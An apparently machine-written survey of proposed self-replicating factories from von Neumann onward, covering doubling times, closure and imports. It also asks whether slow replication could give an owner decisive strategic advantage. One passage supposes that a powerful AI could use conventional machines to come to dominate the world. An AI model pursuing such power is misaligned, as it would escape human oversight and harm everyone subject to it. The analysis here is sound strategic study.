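# Self-replicating factories built from conventional machines: growth, limits and strategic advantage

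## What self-replicating factories are and what is claimed for them

A self-replicating factory is a system of machines that together can build another such system from raw materials and energy. No single machine in it needs to copy itself. A car plant makes cars at a roughly steady rate, but a self-replicating factory can also build more factories, which can do the same, so the stock of machinery grows exponentially.

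One of the best-known proposals for a self-replicating factory came from a 1980 NASA summer study, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The team proposed landing 100 tons of equipment on the Moon as a seed, meaning an initial set of machines that would use only local resources and expand into a full manufacturing complex. More recent writers have considered similar factories on Earth, with AI in charge of the machines. Their interest is partly strategic. They ask whether factories that use machines of ordinary size and take months or years to double would give their first owner a decisive lead over everyone else, or whether that would take something much faster, such as nanotechnology, which here means manufacturing by molecular-scale machines that place atoms precisely.

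### Von Neumann's machine

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show that a machine could make something at least as complex as itself, as living things do. For a long time, the usual objection to this idea was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as a lathe cuts bolts and an assembly line makes cars.

Von Neumann imagined an automaton in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of floating spare parts. The 1948 version had eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds two parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The automaton tests each part that drifts into it (a muscle contracts when stimulated, a girder does not), keeps the part if its instructions require it, and otherwise throws it back. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures,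 named this the kinematic model because it covers movement, contact and joining but not force or energy.

The machine has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine X when it receives a description of X, written φ(X);
- a copier, B, which duplicates descriptions;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn;
- the stored description itself.

C first has B copy φ(X). Then C has A build X from one copy, attaches another copy to the finished X, and releases the pair. If X is the machine A + B + C, the system (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces a second (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which is a working replica with its own instructions. Burks added that in von Neumann's version A uses up the description it works from, so B has to make three copies. Otherwise the parent ends the cycle without instructions, and the number of machines able to reproduce doesn't grow.

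A machine that contains a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the machine avoids this regress by using the same instructions in two ways. The constructor carries them out as commands, and the copier duplicates them without interpreting them, so the description doesn't need to include a description of itself. Biologists have found the same double use in cells, which both translate their DNA and copy it.

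Two more of von Neumann's results apply to factories. If the description also covers another machine D, the system produces D along with each copy of itself, so a self-replicator can also serve as a general-purpose manufacturer. He also argued that there is a threshold of complexity below which each generation is simpler than the last, and above which the process can become, in his word, "explosive". He guessed that, with parts as simple as his, the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

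All of this shows that self-replication involves no logical contradiction, but it provides little engineering detail. Nobody has built the kinematic machine, and von Neumann died in 1957 without completing a design. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, lists fuel, energy and self-repair among the things he left out.

### Why the realistic version is a network

The largest omission is how the parts are made. Von Neumann's automaton is supplied with ready-made parts, and he knew that self-replication becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. The NASA team's example was a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself. Small devices of roughly this kind, which assemble copies of themselves from a few prepared pieces, have turned out to be easy to make. More ambitious machines are harder. Freitas and Merkle recount that a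 1998 conference on evolvable systems offered $1,000 for the most original self-replicating machine demonstrated on site, and nobody entered.

Every part of a self-replicating factory has to be made somewhere. An electric motor needs copper wire, the wire needs a drawing mill, and the mill needs hardened dies, bearings and a motor. Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which the factory may also be unable to make. Engineers call the share of its own parts, materials and labour that a system can supply its closure, which is usually low for a single machine. RepRap, a desktop printer designed to print parts for more printers, makes about half of its own parts and assembles none of them. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* counts assembly as half the job, and therefore rates RepRap at about a quarter of a self-replicating machine.

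Industry as a whole, however, already reproduces its own equipment. Every machine tool in use came out of a factory full of other machine tools, with people doing the work in between. The realistic proposal is therefore for a large set of factories to replicate together, with the people replaced. In its note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and considers individual robots unlikely to copy themselves. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, goes further and treats the entire US economy, all 398 sectors of the government's input-output tables plus robots and computing, as one self-reproducing system. This resembles von Neumann's scheme, in which A, B and C can reproduce only in combination.

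### What makes a design conservative

A conservative design has wide safety margins and uses only known materials and processes that have already run at industrial scale. The NASA study met much of this standard by limiting its seed to established techniques for processing materials. Binder's first instalment is stricter in one respect, since it assumes no technical progress beyond full automation. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from the same series, relaxes the standard to allow thin, short-lived solar panels that nobody yet makes at scale, but it still excludes nanotechnology. Quoted doubling times tend to shorten as designs become less conservative.

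Nanotechnology fails the test. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, describes factories in which arrays of nanoscale devices guide reactive molecules into place. A single processing device might carry out about 100 million reactions per second, which is why people hope for very fast replication. Drexler also said that the hard, dry version could not yet be fabricated, and nobody has built one since. The case for it rests on what Drexler calls exploratory engineering, which he describes, in a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". This method is respectable, but it leaves every component unproven, whereas smelters and milling machines have decades of operating records.

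Engineers can compensate for imperfect prediction with wide margins. An engineer who knows a furnace's output only to within 20% can install 50% more capacity than the estimate calls for and be confident of having enough. But a plant with 50% more machinery for the same output takes 50% longer to reproduce itself. Caution about technology therefore leads to slower replication, which is why the slow case deserves separate study.

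All of these designs assume that machines can do the work people do now, including maintenance and fault-finding, which is a demanding assumption. Binder accepts that it is demanding, but argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

If advanced AI can direct robots well enough to replace human workers, it would fill this gap in closure. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can self-replicate, would greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not.

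A powerful AI might also choose a conservative design, because it could predict more reliably how conventional machines would behave. Stories in which such an AI quickly comes to dominate the world often have it invent nanotechnology, and a standard reply is that no mind could predict the behaviour of untested molecular machinery without long experiment. Even if that is correct, the AI could still calculate the heat balance of a furnace or the load on a crane from textbook data, and use safety margins to cover its errors. It would not need exotic technology if ordinary machines, replicated enough times, could do the job. Predicting how thousands of machines will work together is harder than predicting how each will work alone, and new plants full of proven equipment regularly start up late. Still, the argument shifts the dispute from whether nanotechnology is feasible to whether slow replication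 is fast enough.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If a stock of machinery N₀ doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown to

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

The corresponding continuous growth rate is r = ln 2 / T, or about 0.69 / T.

Estimates often start from a payback time P, the time a piece of capital needs to produce as much, in energy or value, as it took to build. A stock K then yields K/P of new capital per year. If the owner reinvests all of it at once, K grows at the rate r = 1/P, which gives a doubling time of

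T = P × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 P.

Doubling takes less time than payback because the first additions start producing before the rest are finished. In one of Binder's illustrations, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. An economy running on such panels could double no faster than about every seven days, even if nothing else in it required energy.

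Several things make real doubling times longer than this minimum. If a new plant produces nothing until its last machine is in place, the doubling time equals the full replication time, which is the time one system needs to build a copy of itself. Wear also slows growth. With a payback time of one year and a tenth of the stock wearing out each year, the growth rate r falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and the doubling time rises from 8.3 months to 9.2. Ignoring wear, diverting half the output to other uses doubles the doubling time.

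| Doubling time | Growth rate r (per year) | Payback time, if T = 0.69 P | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.3 | about 6 weeks | 1.2 × 10¹⁸-fold | 1.3 × 10³⁶-fold |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 1.4 years | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 7.2 years | 2-fold | 4-fold |

The growth rate in the top row could not last a decade. A 100-ton seed that doubled monthly would outweigh the Moon after five years, so some physical limit must stop it well before then. At one doubling a year, the same seed would reach about 100,000 tons after ten years, roughly the displacement of a large aircraft carrier but negligible beside world industry. Starting size therefore matters as much as speed over the first decade. Even the growth rate in the bottom row, about 15% a year, matches the best single years of China's boom.

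### The claim in dispute

The case for slow self-replicating factories as a source of power is a chain of five steps.

1. Someone can build the factories, with closure high enough that outside supplies do not hold back growth.
2. The factories double in months or a few years. Forethought's tentative figure for the first doublings is on the order of a year, and Binder's is close to it.
3. Physical limits bind late. Energy, ore, land and waste heat leave room for many doublings; thirty of them would multiply the starting stock a billionfold.
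4. The owner pulls away from rivals, so that the gap widens and does not merely persist.
5. The owner can turn the lead into control.

The usual standard for the last step comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes its definition, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Even the richest country, or the one with the strongest army, does not meet this standard if others can still refuse to obey it.

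Engineering studies and input-output tables help show whether the factories would work, how fast they would double and when they would run short of something, but they provide little evidence about strategic advantage because they don't cover rivals. Forethought's first note holds that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage. Its second note, however, starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same rate keep the same ratio. If American output is eight times British output today and both double every year, it will still be eight times British output in ten years. To increase that ratio, the leader needs something more, such as a head start, a faster growth rate or a way to keep others from copying the machines. Slow doubling makes each of these harder to keep, because it gives rivals time to notice and respond.

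## Proposed machines and how long they take to copy themselves

The faster a factory can copy itself, the less time rivals would have to respond. Published estimates of replication time range from five weeks to more than fifty years, for designs as small as a 50 kg box of machine tools and as large as a 443-ton industrial seed. Nobody has built any of these designs, so the estimates depend on their designers' assumptions. In two of the four best-known designs, the designers chose a schedule first and then calculated how much machinery it would require.

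### A factory on the Moon

The Telefactors Working Group, which met the year before the NASA study, chose making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon as its sample task. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that a 100-ton plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years to finish the job.

The NASA team proposed a disc-shaped factory, described by Freitas and Gilbreath, that is 120 metres across and grows at its rim under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry soil to a chemical sector, which separates the minerals and uses hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. A fabrication sector casts parts and finishes them with lasers, and an assembly sector fits them together. Five paving robots make the floor by melting soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight.

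Chemical processing limits how fast the factory can copy itself. The chemical sector weighs between 15 and 76 tons and uses most of the power, 0.38 of 0.47 megawatts at the low end of the team's estimates and 11 of 11.5 megawatts at the high end.

The one-year replication time was an assumption, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) call a "trial" value. The team fixed the seed's mass at 100 tons and its output at 100 tons a year, then estimated how much machinery that output would require. The estimate was 63 to 146 tons, so the assumption was at least consistent. If that range is right, replication would take roughly 0.6 to 1.5 years.

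Some of the estimates behind the total are very rough. Those for the fabrication sector range from 137 kg to 20 tons. Freitas and Gilbreath give 3 tons for electronics in their summary of the seed, whereas Freitas and Merkle cite 7 tons for the chip plant, from one of the study's appendices. The team described its numbers as crude and the design as a proof of principle.

The years are working years, and each one takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory sits idle during the two-week lunar night. The factory therefore spends two calendar years unpacking and then doubles every two calendar years.

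The physicist Gerard O'Neill was much more optimistic about a similar scheme. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he describes a seed of under 50 tons, split between the Moon and orbit and only partly self-replicating, with doubling times as short as two months, a twelfth of the NASA team's calendar figure. In a companion NASA report, *Self-replicating systems* (1980), von Tiesenhausen and Darbro laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration that might have settled such differences, but the factory was never built.

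### A seed for starships

Freitas had already designed a larger seed in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). The probe would fly to another star and land 443 tons of machinery on a moon of a Jupiter-like planet. Over 500 years this seed would grow into a factory of 346,000 tons, and over the next 500 the factory would build and fuel a new starship. If the seed worked on the starship without multiplying first, it would need 390,000 years instead of 1,000.

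The seed includes 111 tons of refineries, 82.5 tons of fabrication robots, 82.5 tons of assembly robots, 64 tons of computers, and two balloon-borne plants, weighing 54 tons together, that collect fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. A 412-megawatt power supply comes down from the starship, although the seed at first needs only about 18 megawatts.

Freitas's seed grows by 1.3% a year, which gives the doubling time of 53.7 years that Freitas and Merkle quote. Growth is slow partly by choice, since Freitas sized the factory to deliver one starship every 500 years, but the machinery is also slow. Freitas gave it roughly the chemical composition of everything American industry consumed in the mid-1970s, which includes 84 elements, some of them very rare. With that composition, the seed has to process about 27 tons of ore for each kilogram of new machinery.

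Electronics is an even tighter bottleneck. Freitas estimated that fabrication robots make chips more than a thousand times more slowly, by mass, than ordinary parts. Making the seed's computers directly would have required 709 tons of chip-making robots, far more than the seed's total mass. Freitas instead proposed starting with a much smaller group, half of which would spend the first 267 years making only more robots like themselves and then switch to making chips.

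The whole design assumed technology about ten times better than that of 1980, but its estimate for memory now looks too cautious. Its six memory stores weigh 54 tons in total and hold about a terabyte each, which today fits on a memory card.

### Robots in the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of machines that would operate in deserts on Earth using only sunlight, air and ordinary dirt. They called the machines auxons, from the Greek for "grow". As Freitas and Merkle describe the design, the robots are 10 to 30 cm long and run on a grid of ceramic tracks that supplies their electricity, with about one robot for every ten square metres. Some dig or haul, others make parts or assemble them, and kilns eight metres long bake new sections of track. The colony mainly extends its own solar array, and it doubles every three to six months.

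In Lackner and Wendt's design, energy determines how fast the colony can copy itself. They planned to extract metals from dirt by heating it with silicon and carbon at up to 2,300 °C, which would use some of the sunlight that powers the colony's growth. They restricted the design to common elements because a machine that needed rare ones would have to heat far more dirt to build each copy.

Parts of the process have been tried in industry, but nobody has run the whole cycle. Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself* that Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant to make aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much. Freitas and Merkle point out that hydrogen leaks easily from equipment at 1,800 °C and can explode in air, and that other studies preferred acid leaching at lower temperatures.

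Lackner and Wendt drew no blueprints for the robots and did not say which elements they would contain. They estimated that development would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. The hundredfold range suggests that the design was far from detailed enough for an engineering estimate.

Bass also writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover North America in ten years, but at six months per doubling it would take sixteen. Ten years allows twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, which would cover an area about the size of Delaware.

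### A machine shop in a box

Carl Feynman's Autofac is smaller and quicker than any of these. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes it as a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kg. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall and a set of machine tools at a fifth of normal scale, including a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a heat-treating oven and equipment for drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and winding motors. An AI system in a distant data centre runs it over WiFi. The owner feeds in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. About a month later, the machine has produced a second working Autofac and a can of scrap and used lubricant.

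Feynman's estimate starts from a full-sized machine shop. The price of its machines, less the cost of the steel in them, gives a generous figure for the labour they embody: about a year's work for one machinist. A professional machinist whom Feynman asked agreed. Tools a fifth of the size finish each job in a fifth of the time. The robot never rests, which saves a factor of four, but it is clumsier than a person, which costs a factor of two:

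1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

The allowance for the robot's clumsiness is the least certain of these factors. If the robot took ten times as long as a machinist on each task, replication would take six months. Machine tool makers may also save a lot of labour with specialised equipment that a general shop lacks. Feynman concedes this and tried to include all such equipment, including an attachment for grinding ball bearings.

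Machining and handling limit how fast the Autofac can copy itself, because the chemistry takes place elsewhere. It receives steel, chips and three kilowatts of electricity from outside, whereas the lunar factory has to produce all of these from soil and sunlight. This accounts for much of the difference between the Autofac's five weeks and the lunar factory's year.

### What people have built

Physical replicators so far assemble parts that somebody else has made. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) lists early examples such as Penrose's chains of wooden blocks and Jacobson's model trains, both from the 1950s. Suthakorn and Chirikjian later demonstrated a replicator made of Lego. People assemble RepRap printers, and RepRap's *Doubling time* notes that some prefer to call this process "exponential assembly".

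*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest hardware, which dates from October 2026. Its robots are built from identical modules, each with two powered joints and a magnetic connector. A human operator steers a parent robot of three or five modules to dock with spare modules one at a time. The spares form a second robot of the same shape, which then separates from the parent. These results are preliminary, and the robot does not make the modules or plan its own movements.

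More complete systems exist in simulation. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) simulated six kinds of small machine that together copy instructions and build more machines, much as von Neumann's A and B do. The simulated world has no gravity, its blocks float freely, and the structures made from them never break.

Industry was already trying to reduce factory labour by 1980. That year, according to Freitas and Zachary, the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots. It expected that within five years 200 people would produce $300 million of goods annually, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output. But such a plant contains many things besides robots.

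### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

Suppose a cutting tool moves at the same speed v whatever its size. A machine of half the length moves half as far for each cut and needs the same number of cuts to copy itself. Replication time is therefore proportional to L/v, where L is the machine's length. Since mass M grows as L³, replication time grows as M^(1/3). The Autofac's tools are five times smaller than normal in each direction, so they are 125 times lighter and should work five times faster, with the same accuracy relative to their size.

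Some equipment works less well when it is made smaller. Small ovens lose heat quickly, and electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of the machine. Feynman guesses that a sensible batch of molten steel is at least a cubic metre, enough for 100 Autofacs. The NASA team was advised that the performance of an acid-leaching plant would fall disproportionately if it were much smaller than a ton. In a factory that starts from raw ore, chemical processing therefore limits miniaturisation well before machine tools do.

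Small tools also make only small parts. Feynman would do most of the copying at the smallest scale and build larger shops only at the end, when someone needs them.

### Does mass predict replication time?

Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some proposed, and drew the trend line

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. The power of 1/4 comes from biology, where it describes how the pace of life slows with size. It is a weak dependence: a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes only ten times as long. For the four designs above, the line gives the following.

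| Design | Mass | Proposed time | Trend line | Proposal compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 working year | 10 years | 10 times faster |
| Starship seed | 443 tons | 53.7 years | 15 years | nearly 4 times slower |
| Auxons | 20 kg (one robot) | about 4.6 months | 14 months | 3 times faster |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 18 months | about 15 times faster |

Freitas and Merkle write that the lunar factory, the starship seed and the auxons all lie close to the trend line relating replication time to mass. They do on a chart that covers nearly twenty orders of magnitude in mass, but anyone planning around such a factory would care a great deal whether it doubles in one year or in ten. Based on the trend, differences in mass would explain only about a tenfold to twelvefold spread in replication time among these designs, but the proposed times differ by a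 factor of more than 500. Most of the variation must come from something else, such as how much of the work each system does for itself and how optimistic its designer was.

The auxons fit the trend as well as they do only because Freitas and Merkle plot a single robot, although only a whole colony can copy itself. A colony the size of a football field would contain about 500 robots, weighing roughly 11 tons in total, not counting tracks, kilns and solar panels. For that mass, the trend predicts a copying time of nearly six years, about fifteen times longer than Lackner and Wendt proposed.

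The biological data have a similar problem. Freitas and Merkle use gestation time for mammals and birds, time to first flowering for trees, and time between cell divisions for bacteria. By this measure humans replicate in nine months, although a newborn can't reproduce for well over a decade.

Freitas and Merkle accept that replication time also depends on a machine's complexity, the number of its parts and how much processing its raw materials need, and that nobody has worked out the proper scaling law for machines. Their chart makes it plausible that replicators a metre or more in size need months or years to copy themselves, but it can't show whether the time is closer to one year or ten. Several of the artificial systems on the chart are only proposals, so it partly compares designers' guesses with the behaviour of animals.

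### Putting half-built factories to work

A factory can grow faster without any better machines if its owner starts using each part of the copy as soon as that part is ready. Freitas and Merkle work this out by dividing the replication cycle into k equal segments and assuming that whatever the system builds in one segment goes to work in the next. With k = 1 the copy is useless until complete, and one factory becomes two by the end of the cycle. With k = 2, the first half of the copy starts work at mid-cycle and by the end has built a quarter of another factory, so the total is 2.25. In general the stock grows in each cycle by a factor of

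(1 + 1/k)^k,

which gives 2.37 for k = 3, 2.44 for k = 4, and approaches e ≈ 2.718 as the segments become very short. After n cycles the stock has grown by eⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. Over twenty cycles that means about 485 million factories where simple doubling would give about one million. The doubling time falls to 69% of the replication time, as in the payback formula.

In the NASA team's version, all existing units cooperate to build the next one. If one unit takes a year to build a copy, N units together take 1/N of a year, so the time to reach N units is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years. After ten working years, the first spent on setup, simple doubling gives 512 units and cooperation gives 12,367. The study's claim that output could reach a million tons a year within ten years depends on the cooperative figure, and those ten working years take twenty calendar years.

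Real factories would grow at a rate between 2ⁿ and eⁿ. Reaching eⁿ would require every segment to deliver a balanced set of working machines. A finished lathe can start work at once, and Chirikjian's group has shown the principle with a small robot. But a half-built blast furnace produces nothing, and a finished one is of little use until a mine can supply it.

### The economic case against large replicators

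Freitas and Merkle think nobody uses large self-replicating machines to get rich because they copy themselves too slowly. They put the replication time of an industrial park or machine shop at between months and a year. A millionfold expansion takes about twenty cycles (2²⁰ is roughly a million), so the owner would wait 2 to 20 years. Venture capitalists usually want their money back in three to five. During the wait, the owner would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines by remote control, while all the output went into making more machines. By then the factory's design would be 2 to 20 years old and perhaps nearly obsolete.

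Freitas and Merkle contrast this with nanoscale replicators that need about 1,000 seconds per cycle. Twenty cycles would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. The book gives 200,000 seconds, which doesn't follow from its figures. On these figures, nanotechnology is between 3,000 and 30,000 times faster than conventional machinery.

That ratio compares an estimate for machinery that resembles existing industry with a round number for machinery that nobody has made. The nanoscale design that Freitas and Merkle worked out, the Merkle-Freitas assembler, is much slower. They find it at least a thousand times slower than living things of the same mass, and claim only that it is at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery. Forethought, which treats nanotechnology as the last stage of industrial growth, suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually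 double in days or weeks. At one week per cycle, twenty cycles take about five months. Nanotechnology would probably still be much faster than conventional machines, but its advantage could be anything from tenfold to many thousandfold.

### Which parts of the objection survive

Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 about a private investor with human operators and a very small seed. Much of the argument changes if AI systems run the factories or a state owns them.

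Human operators are an even bigger obstacle than Freitas and Merkle suggest. If each factory needs its own operators, a millionfold expansion needs a million times as many of them, and skilled people can't be trained that fast at any wage. AI operators remove this limit if they are good enough, because the owner can run more copies of the same software. The owner then pays for computing and electricity instead of wages, and the computers need chips, which are harder for these factories to make than almost anything else.

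The argument from investment horizons is weaker than it looks, even for private owners. In the slow case, the factories double once a year for twenty years. If future value is discounted at a demanding 25% a year, their present value is still about 12,000 times that of the original seed, before operating costs. If falling product prices cut that by 99%, the investor would still have 120 times the original stake. A fund that had to sell after five years would have 32 times as much machinery as it started with.

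Investors would be reluctant because the machines might not work, would cost money to run while earning nothing, and might produce more than anyone would buy. A state can bear these risks and costs more easily. Governments already spend decades and tens of billions of dollars on submarines and fighter aircraft that never earn a return.

Growth takes twenty cycles because the seed is small. An owner who starts with a thousand times more machinery reaches the same size ten cycles sooner, in 1 to 10 years instead of 2 to 20. A government or a large company could start with that much machinery by converting existing factories.

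Obsolescence is harder to dismiss, although Freitas and Merkle overstate one part of it. If the number of machines doubles every cycle, half of them are always less than one cycle old, three-quarters are less than two, and only the seed is as old as the project. The design can also change. The NASA team expected to improve later generations by remote control, provided that the existing machines could make the new parts.

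Somebody who starts later with a better design can still catch up. Suppose one owner starts today with factories that double every year, and a rival starts five years later with a seed of the same size that doubles every six months. The rival draws level in year ten and is ahead after that. AI makes this more likely, because the same systems that can run factories could also speed up the search for better designs. Nanotechnology would be the extreme case, since a newcomer whose machines copied themselves every 1,000 seconds could in principle match twenty years of conventional growth in an afternoon, given enough energy and raw material. An owner of slow factories would therefore have to turn them into a lasting advantage before anyone else had such machines.

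## Parts the factory cannot make and work it cannot do

Almost every design for a self-replicating factory relies on outside supplies. Feynman's Autofac needs a new package of parts for each copy. Such supplies are easy to arrange while the factory is small, but the factory needs twice as much each time it doubles in size, and its suppliers may not increase their output as fast. A factory's closure, or degree of self-sufficiency, therefore affects how large it can grow as well as whether it can copy itself at all.

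### Three tests of closure

The NASA team divided the problem into three tests. The factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. Freitas and Zachary call these qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure. Suppose each copy of a factory contains 10,000 ball bearings. A factory with no bearing grinder fails the first test. One with a grinder but only enough suitable steel for 6,000 bearings fails the second. One with plenty of steel but a grinder that would need five years to make all 10,000 fails the third if the owner wants to double the number of factories every year.

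The usual remedy is to add a machine, but then the new machine's parts have to pass the same tests. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a strategy of finding and filling such gaps repeatedly, then trimming the design. This works only if the gaps shrink. If making each part on the list requires, on average, q new kinds of part, a list that starts with N parts grows to

N × (1 + q + q² + …) = N / (1 − q).

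With q = 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000, and with q = 0.99 it grows to 100,000. If q is 1 or more, the list grows without limit. Freitas and Merkle compare the work to writing a sentence that correctly states how many times it uses each letter, where every correction changes some of the other counts.

Industry as a whole passes all three tests, with human help, but nobody knows how small a set of machines could also pass. Freitas and Merkle mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918. It took in ore, coal, timber and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and made steel, glass, tyres and engines for its cars. To copy itself, it would also have had to make blast furnaces, rolling mills and the 100 miles of railway inside the plant.

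### How the NASA team calculated closure

The NASA team put numbers on one part of the problem, which was whether lunar soil contains enough of the right chemical elements. For each element n, Freitas and Zachary calculate an extraction ratio,

Rₙ = fₙ / (e × sₙ),

where fₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, sₙ is its share of the soil, and e is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which they set at 93% for every element. Rₙ is the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process to get the amount of element n in one kilogram of machinery. The factory can extract all its elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much soil it needs.

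If the factory processes only R kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, it gets the fraction R/Rₙ of what it needs of each scarcer element and has to import the rest. Closure is the share of the machinery's total mass that comes from the soil.

The answer depends heavily on what the factory contains, so the team tried three compositions.

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil per kg of machinery for 100% closure |
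|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry consumed, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US consumption of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Direct estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, the factory could reach more than 90% closure by processing only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. The last few per cent require much more soil because they include elements that are rare in the soil. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the machinery but only 0.001% of the soil. The factory would have to process about 1,075 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery to get enough of it, so processing 14 kg would supply only about 1% of what it needs. Yet this shortage would lower overall closure by only one percentage point. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95% and import the rest as "vitamin parts", much as people get vitamin C from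 food because their bodies can't make it.

These figures cover elements, not finished parts, and a factory with plenty of silicon may still be unable to make a chip. The literature on space manufacturing also contains estimates of 90 to 96% closure, but Freitas and Merkle note that they come from studies of factories that weren't meant to copy themselves. The missing 4 to 10% tends to include the most difficult items, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, so a factory could make 96% of its own mass and still lack the parts it needs to run automatically.

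Chips are usually the first item on the import list because making them takes so much equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the mass of a chip-making machine at about 35,000 times the mass of the chips inside it. A 100-ton seed can hardly spare several tons for equipment that produces a few ounces of parts. The same equipment would add a negligible fraction to the mass of a million-ton factory, which could also use far more of its output. Closure is therefore easier in a large system, which favours owners who can start with a lot of machinery.

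### Leaving out the chips

A designer can also raise closure by avoiding parts the factory can't make. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) applies this approach to a factory that would use 3D printers to build machines from lunar materials. Ellery rules out chip plants, which need around 30 physical and chemical processes and large stocks of reagents, and therefore also modern computers and efficient solar cells. The design instead uses vacuum tubes, as early computers did. The factory could make these mainly from nickel, tungsten and glass or ceramic. They can also last a long time, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for more than 26 years.

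Small networks of electronic "neurons" would replace general-purpose computers. Ellery's group built a circuit of two such neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles. The group was also trying to print an electric motor, because a printer that could make complete motors could make most other machines too. Lathes, pumps, drills and printers are largely arrangements of motors. The group had printed the steel layers of a motor's core, but not yet a complete working motor.

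Even this factory would import sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. It would recycle both elements after using them to process quartz and silicone plastics. Ellery considers this dependence useful because whoever controls the salt supply can prevent runaway replication.

The main weakness of the scheme is that vacuum tubes can't run the kind of AI that is supposed to replace human workers. Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking computer, had 2,400 tubes, whereas a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Computers elsewhere would have to control the factory over a data link, as in Feynman's design, so its growth would still depend on a growing supply of chips even though the factory itself would contain none.

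### Importing the chips at first

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a system that can't copy itself and raising its closure in steps. The first set of machines would weigh about 7.7 tons and include excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It would build a second generation 2.5 times heavier for the same capacity, because the first alloys made on the Moon would be poor. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. By then, robots would have built clean laboratories and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

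In the team's spreadsheet model, 41 tons of cargo from Earth grows into as much as 40,000 tons of machinery, including up to 100,000 humanoid robots, with a new generation every two years. A slower version needs only 12 tons of cargo but ends with 156 tons of machinery. If the factory could never make its own chips, however, the cargo it needed would grow exponentially as the factory did. Electronics account for about 5% of the mass of the first set of machines. At that share, 40,000 tons of machinery would need about 2,000 tons of electronics, nearly fifty times the planned cargo.

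The model makes a stronger case that the factory must start making chips than that it can. Metzger and colleagues simply specify when chip-making begins, and they expect that, after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Their main case also assumes that each 3D printer produces 0.5 kg of parts per hour, several times more than the 0.10 to 0.15 kg that commercial printers then produced. At the commercial printers' speeds, a generation could take ten years instead of two.

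### What a missing part does to growth

Suppose a factory has mass M, grows at rate r and makes a share c of its new mass itself. Each year it needs imports of (1 − c) × r × M. If its suppliers can deliver at most I tons a year, the factory can't add more than

I / (1 − c)

tons a year, however large it becomes. Its growth then changes from exponential to linear. The change comes when its mass reaches

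M = I / ((1 − c) × r).

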